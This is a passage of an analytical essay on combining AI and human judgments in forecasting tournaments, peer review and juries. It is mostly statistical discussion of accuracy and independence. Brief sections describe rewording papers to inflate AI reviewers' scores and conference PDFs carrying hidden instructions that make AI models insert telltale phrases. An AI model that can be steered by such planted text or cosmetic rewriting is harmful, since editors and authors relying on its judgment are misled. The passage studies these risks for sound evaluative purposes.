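The timing is a more serious weakness. The second set of forecasts was made about two months after ChatGPT appeared, when few forecasters can have been using it routinely. The three models in the comparison came out roughly a year or more after that, so nobody could have consulted them. The Metaculus crowd also had little reason to defer to an AI, since it was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 over the 568 questions, about half that of the best model. Finding no influence under these conditions is weak evidence that AI doesn't influence forecasters today.

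Spiro also asked whether AI models had learned their biases from people. Before ChatGPT's launch, the crowd's average error varied across five subjects, such as economics and health, much as the models' did (a correlation of 0.87). Both overestimated the chance of technological events by about 25 percentage points. But the comparison covers only five subjects, and only 16 of the pre-launch questions were about technology. The two averages also rest largely on the same outcomes, so if unusually few technologies happened to arrive, both people and models would look over-optimistic. It is plausible that models inherit human biases, but these data are too limited to test that theory well.

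### How accurate AI forecasters are now

The best AI forecasters have since become about as good as the best human ones. Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best bots, which are automated systems built around one or more AI models. Each team's forecast combines its members' forecasts, usually by taking the median. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better.

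The bots scored -20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus reported that in spring 2026 they scored -1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from -4.87 to 2.37. The organisers had hidden the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so copying does not explain the improvement. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

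The newest results, published on 1 December, are closer still. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of -0.26, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, compared with nine of ten in the spring. AI systems also do well against the wider public. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) noted in August that they held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

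ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, has produced similar results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy. The best, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions drawn from prediction markets and forecasting websites. However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the different questions that they and the AI systems answered. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

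Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, wrote that AI models had not equalled its forecasters in its work for clients, though it admitted the sample was small. It also argued that an AI anchored to market prices will follow the market when the market overreacts to news.

This concern applies to ForecastBench, because forecasters there can see a recent market price for each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with that price. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was demonstrably more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. The benchmark's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored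 about 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged.

In one leading entry, 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. Dominus acknowledges that this doesn't prove copying, since a system could arrive at a similar number by itself. But a market price is already a group judgment, so people who have seen it and then consult an AI that also used it may count the same judgment twice and mistake the AI's forecast for independent confirmation.

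An ordinary assistant asked a quick question may be less accurate than the headline tournament results suggest. The winning bot in spring 2026 ran several research processes in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. Metaculus entered 65 simpler bots, which gave various models the same prompt, and none reached the top ten. Newer models may do better than the ones in those bots.

### How much weight a crowd should give an AI forecaster

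The professionals' team forecast already combines ten people. An AI that matches it in accuracy should therefore count as much as the whole team, and not as an eleventh member. Let H be the expected squared error of the human group's forecast, A that of the AI's, and C the covariance between their errors. If neither leans systematically high or low, the best weight on the AI is

(H − C) / (H + A − 2C).

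When H and A are equal, this weight is one half, whatever the correlation. The correlation r determines how much the group gains, because an even split multiplies the squared error by (1 + r)/2.

The two forecasters will rarely be equally accurate, and the more correlated their errors are, the closer in accuracy they must be for an even split to work well. In the table, a "typical miss" is the square root of the expected squared error.

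| Error correlation between group and AI | Reduction in squared error when they are equally accurate | An even split beats the better forecaster if the other's typical miss is larger by less than | Some weight on the worse forecaster helps if its typical miss is larger by less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | no limit |
| 0.5 | 25% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 11% | 25% |

When a group and an AI forecast a yes-or-no event, their errors are measured against the same outcome, so the correlation between those errors will rarely be close to zero. On Spiro's 568 questions, the best model's typical error was about 38% larger than the crowd's. If the correlation between their errors was above about 0.72, the crowd should have ignored the model. With today's best systems, the same calculation may favour the AI, especially when the human forecasters are amateurs.

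*AI-augmented predictions* anticipated this change with an analogy to chess. People were stronger than computers until about 1994, could still improve a computer's play for another decade, and then fell far behind. Predicting the success of new ventures may already be at the last stage, since adding human judgments can make an AI's predictions worse. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), the best model's ranking of ventures had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual results. Averaging it with the best human's ranking lowered the correlation to 0.67. Averaging it with another strong model's ranking raised the correlation to 0.77, but this improvement was not statistically significant.

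Members who use an AI's advice to improve their own forecasts can give it more weight than is best for the group. Suppose the AI is exactly as accurate as the group's average, their errors are unrelated, and each member's squared error is five times as large as the group's. The group would do best by giving the AI's forecast a weight of one half, which would halve the group's squared error. But each member's own forecast is most accurate when the AI's gets a weight of five sixths. If all members use that weight, the group's squared error falls by only 28%.

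If an AI is at least as accurate as the group's average forecast, sharing its advice cannot increase the group's expected error, whatever weight between 0 and 1 the members give it. At worst, they all adopt its answer and are exactly as accurate as before. The 25 analysts lost accuracy because their adviser, though better than any one of them, was much worse than their average. Whether a shared adviser harms a group therefore depends on how its accuracy compares with that of the group's average, so comparing it with a typical member is misleading.

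A group often won't know how accurate an AI is on the group's questions. For instance, a good record on public events would be a poor guide to the AI's accuracy on a sales forecast that depends on a company's private information. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out when a person who doesn't know the AI's accuracy can still be certain of gaining from its forecast. If the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the person only needs to know that the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum relationship with the truth. Giving the AI's forecast a small weight is then sure to help.

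If the errors go in the same direction, the condition is stricter. In the model's terms, the covariance between the errors must be smaller than the AI forecast's covariance with the truth multiplied by the share of the person's own signal that is noise. The more alike the errors are, the better the AI must be, or the worse the person, before the advice is sure to help. Byun and Wilder found positive correlations between human and AI errors in real forecasting and social science data. Telling the AI to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlations but did not consistently remove them. (Any such correlation also includes the effect of the shared outcome, unless the calculation allows for it.)

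Some evidence supports making the human and AI forecasts separately and then combining them, instead of letting one influence the other. Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd and let them revise their own. The models became between 17% and 28% more accurate, but a simple average of the human forecast and the model's original one was more accurate still. People might use a model's forecast better than these models used the human one, but averaging has the advantage of letting someone choose the weights deliberately.

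Those weights should not depend only on how many AI systems are available. Wilson reports that in summer 2026 the ten best bots scored -0.26 against the professionals, while the median of all 274 scored -12.08. Metaculus had found a similar pattern in the spring, when teams of two to ten bots performed about equally well and teams of 30 or more did clearly worse. A forecasting website that gave every bot one vote would let the weak ones outvote the strong, and if many of the bots ran on similar models, their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

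## Peer reviewers who use the same AI models

Peer review has no agreed right answer, whereas forecasts can be checked against what happens. A journal editor sends a manuscript to two or three researchers in its field, who list its faults and usually recommend accepting or rejecting it. Large computer-science conferences do this for thousands of papers at once. For each paper, an area chair reads the reviews and recommends a decision.

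Having several reviewers is useful because they notice different things. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Only about 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another human's review of the same paper.

Reviewers also disagree about the verdict, so the area chair can see that the decision is uncertain. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An area chair with only one review, or three copies of it, would have had no sign that the decision depended so much on who read the paper.

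Suppose a manuscript has ten serious flaws, and each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing each flaw. Each reviewer finds three on average. If they work independently, together they find an average of 10 × (1 − 0.7³), or about 6.6. Now suppose all three use the same AI model, which finds four of the ten.

| | Flaws in each review | Different flaws in all three reviews | Share of one review's flaws that another repeats |
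|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers work alone | 3 | 6.6 | 30% |
| Reviewers report only the AI's findings | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Reviewers add the AI's findings to their own | 5.8 | 7.9 | 78% |

In the second row, each review is better than before, but the panel as a whole is worse. To make up the loss, the AI would have to find 6.6 flaws by itself. In the third row, the reviews are far more alike than when the reviewers worked alone, yet the authors learn about more flaws. Reviews can therefore be similar without causing a problem. The harm comes when a reviewer reads the AI's list, thinks it is complete and stops looking for other flaws.

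Reviewers also complain of faults that a paper doesn't have. Two careless readers will rarely misread the same passage in the same way, so an area chair can reasonably take a repeated complaint more seriously. But if both reviewers took the complaint from one AI model, the repetition adds no evidence that the fault is real. In the *Nature* study, scientists commented 37 times that an AI reviewer had called something missing when the paper contained it. In one case, the supposedly missing item was a whole calibration procedure with its own equation.

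### Similar wording

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, argue that today's AI systems should not write reviews, partly because their reviews are too similar. They analysed all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under consideration at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. An AI-text detector had classified 21% of these reviews as fully AI-generated.

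The researchers converted each review into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning and style. They then compared pairs of reviews by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. The average similarity was 0.486 for pairs of AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for pairs of other reviews, including those that people had written with some AI help.

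The difference is small (Cohen's d = 0.29). If both sets of similarities follow bell curves, a random pair of AI-generated reviews is more alike than a random pair of the other reviews about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The result is highly statistically significant only because there are more than a hundred million pairs of AI-generated reviews.

More importantly, the paired reviews are of different papers. They show that AI-generated reviews are repetitive from one manuscript to the next, but not whether reviews of the same manuscript are independent, which is what an area chair needs to know.

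Baumann and colleagues had AI agents review 60 randomly chosen ICLR papers. The agents' reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for the human reviews. This difference is large (d = 1.47), and d rose to 1.93 when the researchers compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions, so stock phrases in the summaries can't fully explain it. The agents did repeat stock phrases. For example, "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of more than a fifth of the papers. But the agents all worked from a single prompt, and nobody edited their reviews. Real reviewers ask an assistant different questions and add their own thoughts, so the simulation probably overstates how similar their reviews would be.

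The diversity of AI reviews also depends on how the reviewer is built. *ScholarPeer* (2026) reports a diversity score of 0.43 for human committees, 0.31 for its own system of several cooperating AI agents, and only 0.01 to 0.02 for models with extra training on reviewing. Training on other models' reviews may reduce diversity further. In experiments reported in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), it concentrated the models' ratings and made their reviews of the same paper more alike. The same study warns that embeddings may capture differences in style instead of substance, and that more diverse reviews aren't necessarily better.

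### The same criticisms

Counting criticisms avoids some of this difficulty. Kim, Yoon and colleagues treated two criticisms as the same if they made the same complaint about the same part of a paper. A model did most of the matching, after the researchers tested it on 164 pairs they had labelled by hand. When they compared one criticism from each of two reviews of a paper, the criticisms matched 3.4% of the time for two human reviewers, 5.1% for a human and an AI, and 20.9% for two AI reviewers, even though the AI reviewers ran on models from three different companies.

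The sixfold gap between AI pairs and human pairs is partly due to the length of their reviews. AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms and averaged 4.2, while human reviewers averaged 8.8. A longer review contains more criticisms that could match, but also many more that don't. Multiplying each rate by the average number of criticisms in the other review gives about 0.9 matches per AI criticism and 0.3 per human criticism, so the gap is closer to threefold. An AI limited to five criticisms will also tend to choose the most obvious ones.

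These results suggest that replacing one human reviewer with an AI reduces a panel's diversity a little, while replacing all of them reduces it a lot. Together, the three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the points that the humans had criticised in the papers, but made only 46% of the humans' criticisms.

Those AI reviews came straight from a model, but Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, studied reviews that conferences and journals had received. Gusev used an AI model to list the separate criticisms in each review and group those that a single fix could address. Gusev defines the overlap between two reviews as the number of problems they share, divided by the number in the shorter list. If one reviewer raises five problems, another raises eight, and they have one in common, the overlap is 20%.

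At ICLR, the overlap nearly doubled in a year. (The reviews for the 2027 conference became public in November 2026.)

| | ICLR 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between two reviews of a paper | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Criticisms per review | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Problems shared by two reviews | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| Different problems in three reviews | 19.9 | 19.0 |
| New problems added by a third review | 6.1 | 5.5 |

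The last two rows matter most to authors, and they changed much less than the overlap did. Three reviewers together raised 19 different problems, about one fewer than the year before. The reviews are somewhat less independent, but a third reviewer is still well worth having.

It is also unclear how much of the change is due to AI. ICLR changed its review form for 2027 to ask for "critical" strengths and weaknesses, which may have directed reviewers to the same major problems. Reviewers didn't raise fewer criticisms, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But overlap also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, between reviews in which a detector found no sign of AI. Gusev calculates that 5.6 points of the 9.3-point total rise are associated with reviews the detector flagged, but describes this as accounting, not as an effect of AI use. Some of the other reviewers may have taken ideas from an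 AI and reworded them, which no text detector could identify.

Comparing reviews of the same paper removes the effect of the form. Among ICLR papers with at least two flagged and two unflagged reviews, flagged pairs overlapped 3.0 percentage points more than unflagged pairs in 2024–2025 and 4.5 points more in 2026–2027. In a regression covering five journal sources, the gap was 5.4 points.

Wording explains little of the gap in overlap. When Gusev had a model polish pairs of human reviews from before 2023 without changing their content, the measured overlap rose by only 0.5 points, and rewriting them from an outline raised it by 0.9 points. Before ChatGPT existed, reviews whose style resembled AI writing showed no such gap. A second detector produced a gap of similar size, even though it flagged only 17% of the ICLR 2027 reviews, compared with 63% for the first.

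Still, reviewers chose whether to use AI. Those short of time may be more likely both to ask an assistant and to raise only the obvious complaints, so the comparison can't establish cause. The matching also relied on AI models throughout. Three other models gave results in the same direction, but no human checked the grouping.

Reviews can share more criticisms without becoming more similar as whole texts. On Gusev's embedding measure, reviews of the same ICLR paper were almost exactly as similar in 2027 as in 2026, but the overlap in their criticisms rose sharply. A conference that monitored only the similarity of whole texts would have missed the change.

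The repeated criticisms may still be good ones. In the *Nature* study, experts rated 64% of correct AI criticisms highly significant when a human had also raised them, and 58% when no human had. Some of the new overlap at ICLR may come from several reviewers finding a real flaw that only one would have found before.

### Similar scores

Two reviewers can make different criticisms and give the same score, so agreement in scores has to be measured separately. In the simulation by Baumann and colleagues, the AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. The AI scores were also higher, averaging 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for the human reviewers.

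The AI reviewers probably share tastes that humans lack, although 60 papers are too few to be sure. They could instead agree because they are good at recognising quality, while human scores are mostly noise. But if quality were the only thing the scores had in common, the correlation between AI and human scores would be the square root of the product of the correlation between two AI reviewers (0.49) and the correlation between two humans. To get 0.15, two human reviewers' scores would have to correlate at only about 0.05, which is probably too low even though human reviewers are unreliable.

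AI reviewers can also agree because they barely distinguish between papers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that fully AI-generated reviews of ICLR 2025 papers gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. People who wrote reviews with an AI's help still separated strong papers from weak ones to some extent. An area chair who received three fully AI-generated reviews, all scoring a paper 6, would learn little about its quality from their agreement.

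In real ICLR 2026 reviews, human scores predicted decisions better than scores from AI-generated reviews. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score was higher for the accepted paper about 82% of the time, compared with about 71% for the average AI score. Baumann and colleagues treat this difference as a practical drawback of AI reviewing. But the area chairs had read these scores before deciding, and most of the papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, so the human average probably had more influence on the decisions it was supposed to predict.

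Their argument about manipulation is stronger. They had a model rewrite the 60 papers without adding any experiments, for about 25 cents each. This raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and it worked on models from both companies. A trick that works on a widely used AI model works on everyone who relies on it, whereas learning to flatter one human reviewer doesn't help with the next. Authors who look for errors that reviewers share can therefore make those errors more common, and a correlation measured on honest submissions would not reveal this.

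### The randomised experiment at ICML 2026

The best evidence on what happens when reviewers may use AI comes from ICML 2026, a conference with 24,661 submissions and 17,886 reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study done with the conference's organisers, compares two policies. One banned AI models entirely, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish their writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

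Authors could insist on the ban. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left the rest under the permissive policy.

| | AI banned | Limited AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Standard deviation of papers' average scores | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
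| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Only the difference in length and the permissive policy's slight advantage in area chairs' ratings of review quality were clearly more than chance. A second part of the experiment randomly assigned 1,920 willing reviewers to one policy or the other and compared their reviews of the same 940 papers. The two groups' scores differed by 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.067 to 0.071.

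Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using an AI model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in a way the policy prohibited. About 15% of the permissive group had asked an AI to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses, and 24% had used one to brainstorm feedback or questions. The survey left out reviewers the organisers had already caught. For papers under the ban, the organisers had hidden instructions in each PDF that made an AI model insert two telltale phrases into its output. One respondent wrote of sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

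The experiment therefore measured the effect of a policy rather than of AI use itself, and it is hard to tell how much the policies changed behaviour. In the survey, 91.5% of the permissive group reported using AI, 69 percentage points more than under the ban. But a text detector classified 48% of the reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, against 35% for the permissive policy, a difference of only 13 points.

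How much the null result rules out depends on how much the policy changed AI use. If the policy changed scores only by changing AI use, dividing its effect on scores by the difference in use gives the effect of using AI. At the upper end of the confidence interval, AI raises a reviewer's score by about 0.1 points using the survey's figure for that difference, and by more than half a point using the detector's, which would be a large effect on a six-point scale.

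The published outcomes do not include agreement between reviewers of the same paper, and the near-zero effects do not show whether AI advice changed it. If the advice raised all reviewers' scores on half of the papers and lowered them by the same amount on the other half, the average score would stay the same. The acceptance rate would also stay the same, since a conference accepts roughly as many papers as it has room for, but the conference might accept different papers.

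The spread of papers' average scores gives a little indirect evidence about whether reviewers agreed more. By the formula for the error of an average, these averages vary more from paper to paper when reviewers' scores are more correlated. With four reviewers per paper, a rise in correlation from 0.35 to 0.45 would widen the spread by about 7%, from 0.74 to about 0.79. The spread under the permissive policy was 0.72, which counts against a large increase in agreement, unless AI use also made individual reviewers' scores less varied and so hid the effect.

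Overlap between ICML reviews rose from 8.4% in 2025 to 11.6% in 2026, according to Gusev. The change in AI policy may not explain the rise, because the conference also changed its review form between those years, and the public records don't show which policy applied to each review. The organisers have that information and could calculate the overlap under each policy from reviews they already hold.

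Even allowed uses of AI, such as explaining a difficult paper, might reduce the independence of reviews. If three reviewers all rely on a summary that leaves out a weak assumption, none of them may think to question it.

### Where the AI enters the process

Conferences have tried several ways of using AI officially, and these differ in how well they protect the reviewers' independence.

ICLR 2025 gave reviewers AI feedback on reviews they had already drafted. In a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews, Kim, Deng and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their text. The revised reviews were longer, and judges who didn't know which were which found them more informative. Because each reviewer had already formed an opinion of the paper, the AI had less opportunity to introduce the same criticisms into every review. It could still make reviews more alike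 if it kept suggesting the same additions. Comparing the overlap between reviews before and after the feedback would test for this.

AAAI-26, another large AI conference, kept AI reviews separate from human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer. Generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

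In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in spotting technical errors. Among reviewers and more senior committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper, but the true figure may be higher because people often underestimate how much advice affects them.

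The label lets an area chair treat the AI's criticisms as coming from one source, however many papers or reviewers the AI serves. This works only if the human reviewers write their own reviews first and haven't privately consulted a similar model. They probably wrote first in most cases, because they received the survey when the reviews became available to them, which was the start of the authors' reply period for papers that passed the first round. If two reviewers have consulted a similar model, the area chair may see three reviews making the same point and count one opinion three times.

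Baumann and colleagues describe a NeurIPS 2026 experiment that randomly assigns volunteers to review without help, with an AI model they can question freely, or with a more structured AI tool. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing how the reviewers produced them.

Of these arrangements, an official tool for writing reviews is the most likely to make reviewers alike. At present, reviewers choose different models and ask them different things. Some respondents to the ICML survey wanted conferences to supply a single approved model and a "curated set of allowed prompts". This would help with confidentiality and fairness, but it would also give everybody much the same advice. However, an official tool can record the advice it gives each reviewer, so organisers could find out which criticisms came from it. The NeurIPS ratings won't reveal a loss of diversity if area chairs judge each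 review by itself, because three excellent reviews that make the same five points would all get high marks.

EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing, chose the most cautious design. It shows AI reviews only to authors, after they have replied to the human reviewers, and doesn't use them in the decision. This protects the reviewers' independence, but it also means the area chair can't use anything the AI finds.

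### If AI reviews are better than experts' reviews

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes the strongest case so far for the quality of AI reviews. It uses 124 manuscripts from a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to review researchers' drafts. The human reviews were unusually good. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated theirs as high or very high in quality, and former editors of major journals called the reviews among the best they had seen.

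Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, first with only the manuscript and the human reviewers' instructions, then with a specially written prompt and web search. A model from a different company compared the AI and human reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample of the pairs. The AI reviews were rated better on every criterion by wide margins. They contained no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate.

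This is a marked change from the *Nature* study, which used older models and found that AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer of each paper. Earlier comparisons had also conflicted. King and Worthington mention two of them. In the first, which covered 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the second, which covered 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, editors preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

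So an editor who can get only one review should now probably ask an AI for it. But editors usually get several, and King and Worthington compared one human review with one AI review. Only ten of their manuscripts had a second human review, and they note that they did not measure the collective consequences of switching to AI.

As with forecasts, the fair comparison is between the AI and the whole group. With the ten-flaw manuscript, an AI that finds five flaws beats any single reviewer but not the three together, while one that finds seven beats the three together. The comparison therefore depends on how much one AI review covers, so improvements in single reviews are relevant.

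The *Nature* study gives a rough estimate for older models. One AI reviewer raised 36% of the best human criticisms (those that experts judged correct, significant and well supported), and three together raised 59%. The limit of five criticisms lowered these figures. On a benchmark that Kim, Yoon and colleagues built from the same material, GPT-5.4 found 27% of such criticisms when it could make five and 42% when it could make fifteen. Newer models may find considerably more, but a single AI review would have to improve a great deal to make several human reviewers redundant.

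Human reviewers also share blind spots. In one conference experiment that Kim, Deng and colleagues cite, only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a flaw the researchers had planted, while GPT-4 could identify certain planted flaws. An AI reviewer helps most with flaws that human reviewers tend to miss. Biswas and colleagues planted errors in published papers, and the AAAI-26 system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a model given a single simple prompt.

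The remaining 36% illustrate the danger of relying on one system everywhere. A human reviewer who misses an error at one journal doesn't affect what the next journal's reviewers notice. Authors can also take a rejected manuscript to another journal, and the NeurIPS experiments suggest that they will often get a different opinion there. If every journal used the same AI reviewer, an error that it missed once might pass at all of them, and a good paper that it undervalued might be rejected by all of them.

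For now, the evidence favours adding one labelled AI review to several human ones over replacing the humans or letting each of them consult the AI first. The editor gets a review from an AI that is better at finding technical errors, and keeps human reviewers who may notice something else. An editor who can no longer find three willing experts could replace one of them with an AI without losing much diversity. Replacing the other two with more AI reviews would add much less, even if each was better than the human review it replaced.

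## Jurors who consult an AI

Courts forbid jurors to seek information about a case outside the courtroom, so a jury cannot choose to add an AI's opinion to its deliberations, as a journal editor can add one to the reviewers' reports. But suppose twelve jurors must decide whether a partial fingerprint ties the defendant to a burglary. When they go home at night, any of them could ask a chatbot how reliable such prints are.

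### What courts tell jurors

The ban on outside research is older than chatbots, and some courts still rely on its general wording. The Ninth Circuit's *Conduct of the Jury*, a model instruction for civil trials in federal courts in the western United States, was last updated in August 2026. It forbids jurors from searching the internet or using "other reference materials", and it lists seven social media platforms but no AI tools.

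In the New Mexico Supreme Court's *Proposed Revisions to the Uniform Jury Instructions* (2025), a committee recommended that judges tell civil jurors more explicitly that the ban on internet resources includes "the use of artificial intelligence (AI) such as ChatGPT". The California Lawyers Association (2026) suggested adding "applications" to the list of reference materials that civil jurors must avoid.

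In New South Wales, a juror who makes inquiries about the accused or the trial commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, according to *The Jury*, a guide for judges from the Judicial Commission of NSW. Inquiries include asking any person a question and doing any research, including on the internet. Consulting a chatbot would presumably count as research. In England and Wales, *The Criminal Procedure Rules* require courts to give jurors written notice that they must not research the case or share such research with other jurors.

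Naming AI in these instructions seems worthwhile because a juror who would never look up the defendant might ask an assistant what "reasonable doubt" means without thinking of it as research. The National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) urges lawyers to request instructions that mention generative AI. It warns that a chatbot can give a confident, legal-sounding answer without accounting for which state's law applies or whether the case is civil or criminal.

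It is harder to tell whether explicit warnings would change what jurors do. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) explains in *Jurors and New Media Research Highlights* that courts don't know how often jurors misuse new media, so they can't measure whether their precautions work.

### Cases that have come to light

Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026) reports that in June, during jury selection for a murder trial in Georgia, a court clerk told the judge that a prospective juror had asked ChatGPT about the case and shared the answer with others who were waiting. One person's use of the AI could therefore have influenced many prospective jurors. The judge held that person in contempt, released the rest of the group and rescheduled the trial for November.

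During a long Florida trial over opioid prescriptions, one juror sent the judge a note accusing another of bullying. According to the ABA Journal's *Judge declares mistrial in opioid case with deadlocked, squabbling jury*, the juror had apparently written the note with Google's Gemini. The judge dismissed the accused juror and, days later, declared a mistrial because the jury could not agree.

Courts already punish jurors severely for ordinary internet research. The Press Association's *Jail for Cardiff juror who did his own research into murder trial* (2025) reports a four-month sentence for a juror who read a newspaper article about a legal doctrine and told other jurors about it. The court discharged the jury and selected a new one.

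In that case the authorities could examine the juror's phone and identify the article. A chatbot's answer may be harder to trace because, as an opinion piece in The Listener points out, the chatbot generates it on the spot and no fixed document exists. To decide whether the answer affected a verdict, a judge would need to know what the juror asked, what the chatbot replied and how the juror used the reply. As of June 2026, the National Law Review knew of no report of a civil verdict overturned because a juror had used AI. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that jurors rarely use AI, since most who did would have no reason to mention it.

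### The legal objection and the statistical one

Courts object to jurors consulting an AI because it is unfair to the parties. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 101. Cautionary Admonitions* (2025), an instruction for criminal trials, warns jurors that outside information may be unreliable and that the parties will have no chance to examine it or respond. A fingerprint examiner testifies under oath, and the defence can ask how often examiners make mistakes, but nobody can cross-examine a chatbot that a juror consulted at home.

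This objection applies even if only one juror asks and the answer is correct. The statistical objection is that several jurors may pick up the same error, so it depends on how many of them use the AI and how often it is wrong. If a judge admitted an AI's analysis of the fingerprint as evidence, only the statistical objection would apply. Both sides could challenge the analysis in court, but all twelve jurors would hear it and might all be misled by it.

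Some experimental evidence supports the courts' preference for hearing both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. When two AI debaters argued for opposite answers, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.25% to 48.75%).

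The single AI argued for the false statement as often as for the true one, so a person who always believed it would have been right half the time. An ordinary assistant tries to give the right answer, so it should be right more often. But the result suggests that people had trouble telling from one side's argument alone whether that side was right.

A weighted vote among several people was the most accurate method, and its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These people were judging facts about technology, with no witnesses or defendant, so the experiment can't show how accurate an AI-advised jury would be. *From Brainstorming to Juror?* discusses a simulated trial, but its jurors were AI models. Real trials don't provide this evidence either, because courts rarely learn for certain whether a verdict was right. A useful experiment would need mock trials with a known answer, human jurors,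 and random assignment to an AI adviser or none.

### Why the first ballot matters

A jury's first vote usually predicts its verdict, so deliberation may not correct a mistake that jurors share at the start. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, in *The American Jury* (1966), reconstructed the first ballots of 225 criminal juries from interviews with jurors. Juries convicted 86% of the time when seven to eleven jurors initially voted to convict, and acquitted 91% of the time when one to five did. They compared deliberation to developing a film, which brings out a picture that is already there.

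That comparison is probably overstated. Strong evidence could produce both a large first majority and a matching verdict, even if deliberation influenced close cases. Sandys and Dillehay (1995), who interviewed jurors after felony trials, found that juries usually talked about the case before they first voted. Some of the persuasion that Kalven and Zeisel thought unimportant may therefore have happened before the first ballot. A chatbot's answer could also spread among jurors during this early discussion.

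In mock-jury experiments, MacCoun and Kerr (1988) found that jurors who favoured acquittal were more persuasive than an equally large group who favoured conviction, at least when the jury had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. An AI's mistaken argument for acquittal might therefore be harder to overcome than a mistaken argument for guilt.

A minority can also prevent a verdict without persuading anyone. *Lindsay Clancy's attorney asks judge to investigate the lone juror* (Casey, 2026) describes a Massachusetts murder trial that ended in a mistrial although 11 of the 12 jurors agreed. So a wrong majority on the first ballot makes a wrong verdict much more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

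### Twelve jurors and one AI

Suppose each of the twelve jurors in the burglary trial has a 65% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. At least seven of them vote correctly on the first ballot about 79% of the time. They split six to six about 13% of the time, and a majority is wrong in the remaining 8%.

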